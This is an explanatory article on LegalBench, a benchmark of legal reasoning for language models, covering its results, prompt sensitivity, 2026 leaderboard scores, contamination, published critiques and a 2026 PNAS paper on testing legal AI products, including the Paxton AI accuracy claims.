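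The 97 per cent on ordinary hearsay may also overstate how well a model can identify hearsay. A model that labelled every out-of-court statement as hearsay would get all of those questions right and all of the questions in the last row wrong. GPT-3.5's results are fairly close to that pattern. GPT-4 did better but still got more than half of the statements offered for another purpose wrong, and a lawyer would be most likely to want help with those.

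Guha and colleagues warn that the groups are too small for rigorous statistics. The difference between 25 and 45 per cent is only four questions. However, the explanations support the same conclusion. The grader found that 75.5 per cent of GPT-4's hearsay explanations were correct, but only 47.9 per cent contained the necessary analysis. In one explanation, GPT-4 recited the rule and applied it to a remark that a driver had been on his phone, but didn't explain why using the phone was relevant to whether he drove negligently.

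### How much the prompt matters

The main study used one prompt per task. In three smaller experiments, the team varied the prompt to see how much the scores changed.

Guha and colleagues first tested whether a model needs the prompt to state the rule. They gave GPT-3.5 some prompts that only named a rule, such as diversity jurisdiction, and others that spelled out its requirements. Neither kind included solved examples. Spelling out the rule raised the score considerably on Abercrombie, the UCC task and two of the diversity tasks. On the other tasks, it made little difference or lowered the score. Guha and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have already learned some of the rules from its training data, and that some of the facts may have been too difficult for it even when the prompt spelled out the rule. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

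The team next compared GPT-3.5's performance with instructions in legal language and in plain language. For five tasks, they took the formal instructions used by the original, legally trained annotators and wrote a simpler version of each. The model did better with the plain version on four of the five, by as much as 21 points of balanced accuracy. It did substantially worse with the plain version on the fifth, about whether someone may keep confidential information after an agreement ends. Five tasks and one model are too few to support a general rule.

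The choice of solved examples in the prompt also affected scores. For each of eight yes-or-no tasks, the team drew four examples at random, two for each answer, and repeated this five times. They tested the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Incite-Instruct-7B. Scores from the best and worst prompts differed significantly on all eight tasks for the open model and on six for GPT-3.5. On Overruling, the open model's best prompt beat its worst by more than 20 points, even though both used the same instructions.

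Guha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because better prompts might raise them. The experiments also give reason to distrust small differences between models. Claude-1 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.5 points on conclusions, but different examples could easily have reversed their order.

### The scores in 2026

The most current public scores come from Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes rankings. Its LegalBench leaderboard of 13 October 2026 covers 151 models. Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. GPT-5.6 Sol is tenth with 86.97, less than two points behind the leader.

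These figures are hard to compare with the 2023 table. The questions appear not to have changed, since Hazy Research lists only one release of LegalBench, version 1 of August 2023, but the method may differ. Vals AI describes the six types of reasoning and shows a sample question, but its leaderboard page doesn't specify which of the 162 tasks it uses, what the prompts contain or how it combines the results into one percentage. It may not use every task, because 30 of them, including all 16 based on forum posts, carry licences that rule out commercial use. Without the forum posts, only one issue-spotting task would remain.

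In 2023 a model had to answer a classification question immediately, on a single line. Many current models can write out their reasoning first, and Vals AI lists scores for some of them with and without this feature. With it on, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 65.96 to 76.08 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 82.84 to 84.60, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower.

A few older models appear in both sets of results, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-3.5's five category scores from 2023, excluding the explanations, average 64.9, and Vals AI gives it 64.37. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 averages 50.6 in the 2023 results and gets 53.70 from Vals AI. These figures suggest that the two scales don't differ greatly, but two models are too few to establish that they are the same, and the versions of GPT-3.5 may not match.

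Comparing scores within the newer leaderboard is a safer way to measure progress. GPT-3.5 scores 64.37 per cent there, GPT-4 Turbo (a later version of GPT-4) scores 80.46, and Claude Fable 5, the leader in October 2026, scores 88.56. Claude Fable 5 therefore makes about two-fifths fewer errors than GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the recent gains have been small. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 87.03, about 1.5 points below Claude Fable 5.

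Other evaluations also use LegalBench. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms points to HELM Lite, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes LegalBench in its section on law. Scores from different evaluators may differ. Hazy Research supplies standard prompts and scoring code but also invites users to change which items serve as solved examples and which as test questions, so a LegalBench score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was obtained.

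The leading model is 11.44 points short of a perfect score, but the real room for improvement is probably smaller because some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. The sample question from Vals AI is "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice that someone is being sued. One model answered Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 only as a further source of requirements. Vals AI marked this answer incorrect but acknowledged that both rules deal with notice and that the question doesn't specify notice of a lawsuit.

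## How LegalBench has been used and criticised, and what Ho now argues

LegalBench is now a common test for new models. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continuing the training of frontier models, includes all 162 tasks, with 89,485 questions, among its tests. It sorts the tasks into five categories instead of six, leaving out rule-application, so the results measure whether a model reaches the right answer but not whether it can justify it. The tasks vary a lot in size. One task on citizenship law supplies about 95 per cent of the questions in the rule category, so an average over those questions would mostly measure knowledge of citizenship law.

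The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes LegalBench as one of the most widely used benchmarks for legal reasoning, and another, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), calls it the most comprehensive in English. In their 2024 chapter, Guha and colleagues report that AI researchers had used it to study prompting, extra training on legal text and more efficient evaluation. Legal scholars were more interested in its finding that models labelled documents well, and several went on to use models in their own empirical research.

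Some other benchmarks are closer to the work of lawyers and judges. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes CaseGen, a Chinese benchmark in which a model drafts a defence statement, sets out the facts of a trial, writes the legal reasoning and produces a judgment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for AI in judicial work, groups LegalBench with tests that typically use multiple-choice or short-answer questions. It classifies its own questions by type of risk as well as by task.

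Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily make a test more realistic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) describes LexEval, another benchmark, as the most comprehensive test of accuracy on legal tasks, but finds many of its tasks "highly standardized" and unlike real legal work.

### The limits its authors stated

The 2023 paper lists what LegalBench leaves out. Contracts, statutory codes and judicial opinions can run to hundreds of pages, but the longest LegalBench inputs are about two pages. No task requires a model to reason by analogy from earlier cases, a large part of legal argument in common-law systems. The tasks lean towards contracts, civil procedure and US federal law, all are in English, and each tests only one type of reasoning.

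Guha and colleagues also left out subjective and ambiguous questions, which are common in legal practice. The 2024 chapter gives the example of whether a claim is likely to succeed in court. Good lawyers agree about hopeless claims and obvious winners but can reasonably disagree about the rest, so for those there is no firm answer to score a model against. The chapter suggests grading the arguments a model makes for each side instead of its prediction, though this requires expensive human graders. A second language model could grade them more cheaply, but such graders tend to favour longer answers and answers from the same underlying model.

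### Contamination

Developers train commercial models on much of the web, so the training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Guha and colleagues sorted their tasks by this risk in 2023. Besides the 101 tasks from published datasets, 29 were original but already online, including hearsay and Abercrombie, and only 32 had never appeared online. The team then published the whole benchmark, which put those 32 online too. NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, requires the release of benchmark data, with few exceptions.

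One LegalBench task has a built-in check for memorisation. Its 300 questions about judicial ethics in New York come from rulings issued in 2010, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Most models available in mid-2023 could have been trained on the older rulings but not the newer ones, so a much better score on the older ones would have suggested memorisation. The check is of little use for models trained since then, because their training data may include rulings from all four years.

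The paper's documentation also lists fine-tuning as a possible use of the data. LegalBench's creators therefore foresaw that developers might train models on it, but a model's later score on the same questions would mean very little. Guha and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks now "come with expiration dates". The high scores of 2026 don't necessarily come from memorisation, since a capable model would also score well.

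### Criticism from Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that a legal task is easy to evaluate when it has a clear right answer and the model can see all the information it needs. Their example is sorting requests for legal help by area of law, for which they cite the project that supplied LegalBench's forum tasks. A court filing is harder to evaluate because lawyers can reasonably choose different strategies, so no single version is correct. They conclude that the tasks that would change the profession most are the hardest to evaluate, and that people are most likely to overestimate AI's ability to do them. LegalBench mostly contains tasks of the easier kind. This criticism doesn't come entirely from outside, since Henderson is also one of LegalBench's 40 authors.

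They also doubt that a high score on a legal test demonstrates legal reasoning. GPT-4 solved most of the programming problems it was given that predated its September 2021 training cut-off but failed on later ones, which strongly suggests memorisation. Even if the exact question wasn't in a model's training data, similar ones probably were, and the model may be able to answer without much reasoning. This is a particular problem with the bar exam, which overemphasises knowledge of the law, a strength of language models, and underemphasises practical skills.

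The criticism that applies most directly to LegalBench is about its prompts. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as a broader test than earlier ones, but point out that its creators chose a fixed set of prompts. Someone who knows little law and words a question differently could get much worse results. LegalBench's own experiments with prompts support this.

They also cite LegalBench as an example of lawyers helping to design the tests, which they recommend. But they expect that watching lawyers use AI in their daily work would be more informative, because the tools are so new that people don't yet agree on what to measure. They knew of no such studies in law at the time, though medicine had several.

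Guha and colleagues had already conceded much of this in the 2023 paper. They warned against using LegalBench scores as "the sole justification for AI deployments" and told practitioners to test any system on data from their own work. This is sound advice, but a small firm or legal aid office may lack the money and expertise to follow it.

### Why Ho and his co-authors say that legal AI lacks legibility

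*There is no free benchmark*, which Guha, Zhang and colleagues published in *PNAS* in July 2026, asks who should do this testing. Guha led the research, and Ho and Julian Nyarko jointly supervised it, so three of LegalBench's four founders took part. The paper includes LegalBench among the benchmarks that focus narrowly on a model's "reasoning" in isolation. It also cites LegalBench and CaseHOLD when it observes that the ways academics save money on benchmarks often make the benchmarks narrower and less representative.

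Their main complaint is that legal AI lacks legibility. A field is legible if the public can find benchmark results for the AI systems that people in it commonly use. This doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. Drug regulators, similarly, rely on human trials because they can't tell from a drug's chemical structure whether it is safe. LegalBench provides little legibility because it tests general models, while many lawyers use products from companies such as LexisNexis or Harvey that combine a model with other software and data.

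Ho made the same case in Stanford HAI's article about the paper. He said, "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," including what mistakes they make and how often. The paper describes several consequences. Lawyers have a professional duty to understand the risks of their tools but can't get the information they need. Developers can't learn from each other's failures. Courts have adopted rules that make lawyers disclose any use of AI, however trivial, partly because they can't tell which uses are risky.

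Law is also harder to test than many other fields. Grading by hand is expensive, and the right answer can depend on the place and the year, so a thorough test of eviction advice might need separate answers for every county, updated regularly. Lawyers are also less used than doctors to measuring the results of their work, and more often measure effort, such as hours spent.

The paper also states that, apart from document searches in litigation, no public benchmarks exist for large parts of legal practice, "like drafting briefs, redlining contracts, or answering legal research questions". This claim was already too broad when *PNAS* accepted the paper in October 2025. CaseGen, which a survey had described that August, tests how well models draft defence statements, although for Chinese courts. The paper itself cites a public set of legal research test questions from a study that Ho co-wrote.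 Neither exception covers redlining, in which a lawyer marks up a contract with proposed changes. The claim is more convincing as a description of how little American legal products are tested.

### Six choices that shape a benchmark

Guha and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a benchmark makes six choices, each of which can distort the result. Several of their examples come from outside law.

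| Choice | What the tester decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Which jobs to test | A test of summarising alone can hide poor drafting or reasoning |
| Benchmark construction | Which questions or documents to use | Easy or untypical samples produce a misleading score |
| Evaluation protocol | How to prompt and configure each system, and how often to run it | Google reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, but GPT-4 won when both ran under the same conditions |
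| Measurements | What to score, and for which groups of cases | A model for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 out of 1 overall but 0.77 on the most critical cases |
| Choice of systems | Which products and versions to include | Meta's entry in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, differed from the model it released |
| Transparency | How much of the data and code to publish | Outsiders can't check a secret test, but developers can train on a public one |

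Both legal examples concern benchmark construction. The first comes from Ho's study of legal research tools. According to Stanford HAI's account, vendors were promoting tools as able to "avoid" hallucinations by combining a language model with a database of legal documents. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products tested in the study hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. The 33 per cent rate was for a Thomson Reuters tool, and the company responded by disclosing its internal error rate, 10 per cent, for the first time.

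Different questions or different definitions of a hallucination and an error could explain the gap. The Stanford researchers published details of their test, but Thomson Reuters didn't, so outsiders can't tell which figure better reflects ordinary use. The episode shows that outside testing can push a company to disclose more.

### The Paxton example and LegalBench's overruling task

The second example is Paxton AI, which sells legal research software. Guha and colleagues criticise it for advertising over 94 per cent accuracy on a very easy dataset, but they seem to have combined two announcements the company made in July 2024.

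The first was about a citator, a tool that tells lawyers whether later courts have overruled or questioned a case. Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton AI Launches ‘Citator’, Publishes Accuracy Scores* (2024) reported it on 8 July. Paxton AI claimed 94 per cent accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Casehold dataset" of 2,400 examples, 1,181 of which were overrulings. CaseHOLD is far larger and covers holdings, so Paxton AI must have used different data. The size and subject match Overruling, the Casetext dataset that Zheng and colleagues used alongside CaseHOLD. LegalBench's "overruling" task also has 2,400 samples from Casetext, so Paxton AI almost certainly used the same data.

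The dataset is easy partly because of its explicit wording and partly because Casetext drew the sentences that don't overrule a case at random from its collection of legal texts, so many have nothing to do with overruling. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a search that turned up a syringe in a purse. According to the *PNAS* paper, even models that only count words achieve "near-perfect" results. That may be slightly exaggerated, since the simple baseline in the CaseHOLD study had an F1 score of 0.910, but BERT's score of 0.958 was already about the same as the 0.95 of Paxton's citator.

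The balance of the dataset also makes a citator look more reliable than it would be in practice. Paxton's tool wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the examples that weren't overrulings. Almost half the dataset consists of overrulings, but Zheng and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of cases overrule another. If one case in a hundred overruled another, a tool with the same error rates would raise about ten false alarms for every overruling it found. Paxton also published a lower figure, 86 per cent, from its own test on cases that attorneys had reviewed. The *PNAS* paper doesn't mention this result.

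The headline quoted in the *PNAS* paper, about a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark", belongs to the second announcement. Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024) covered it on 30 July and described the two benchmarks as separate. This time Paxton AI used 1,600 questions, such as whether a case exists or which judge wrote the majority opinion. The tool scored 93.82 per cent, which became "94%+" in the headline, but that excludes questions it declined to answer. Counting those, it answered 83.3 per cent correctly. The test contained none of the benchmark's six most complex tasks, which were missing from the published data. The mix-up is a factual error in the *PNAS* paper, but both announcements support its point that a single percentage means little without the details of the test.

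### Why no one is well placed to do the testing

Vendors have the money and technical skill to test their own products, but they also want to sell them. They can choose favourable tasks, report only averages or submit a specially tuned version. Guha and colleagues rate them poorly on all six choices. Because legal work is confidential, vendors may not know how customers use their products.

Law firms know what lawyers need and have realistic documents to test with. But a firm that finds a better tool gains an advantage over its competitors, so it has little reason to share its test results. Firms could pool their resources, but the largest would probably pay the most and choose tasks that suit them rather than ones that matter to solo lawyers or public interest groups.

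Academics are more independent and know how to test rigorously, but they struggle to get access because vendors often sell only to institutions such as law firms, and confidentiality rules keep real legal work out of reach. They also usually have to publish their data, which makes contamination more likely. Journals reward new benchmarks more than retesting on old ones, which may partly explain why a company, Vals AI, now publishes the most current LegalBench scores.

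Public bodies, such as bar associations and government agencies, have a mandate to test a wide range of products and publish what they find. But most lack the staff and money to do this, and a federal agency might struggle to write good questions about state law.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the paper presents no new data. Law firms rate well on construction, protocol and measurements, while public bodies rate well on task definition, choice of systems and transparency. Still, these complementary strengths support the paper's suggestion that different institutions should share the work.

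### What the paper proposes for different budgets

Guha and colleagues don't recommend a single institution for every situation. Ho told Stanford HAI that the key "is to recognize the institutional constraints at the beginning and work from there". The paper describes three levels of funding, each roughly a tenth of the one above, but gives no dollar amounts, so it is hard to judge how realistic the plans are.

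With a large budget, one independent body would run the whole programme and repeat it regularly, perhaps every year. The proposal is modelled on the facial recognition testing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has run since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data, which makes cheating harder. The authors think that NIST could do the same for legal AI, but only if it recovered from recent budget cuts. A large foundation is another possibility.

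With a medium budget, an organisation would coordinate a consortium. Public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, academics would design the procedures, law firms would contribute money and legal expertise, and vendors would give technical support. MLPerf, which universities and technology companies set up in 2018 to compare the speed of AI hardware, is the precedent. Law firms might insist on seeing the results before the public does, since otherwise their competitors would benefit without paying. Early access would undermine the legibility the consortium was meant to provide.

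Under the paper's proposal, a funder with a small budget would give grants for narrow projects, with priority for tools that serve people who can't afford a lawyer. These users are least able to check an answer and may suffer most from a bad one. A grant might pay for a test of whether ChatGPT or Claude gives accurate advice on bankruptcy, housing or child custody. LegalBench's forum tasks involve similar problems, but they test only whether a model can identify the area of law a post concerns, not whether it can tell the person who wrote it what to do.
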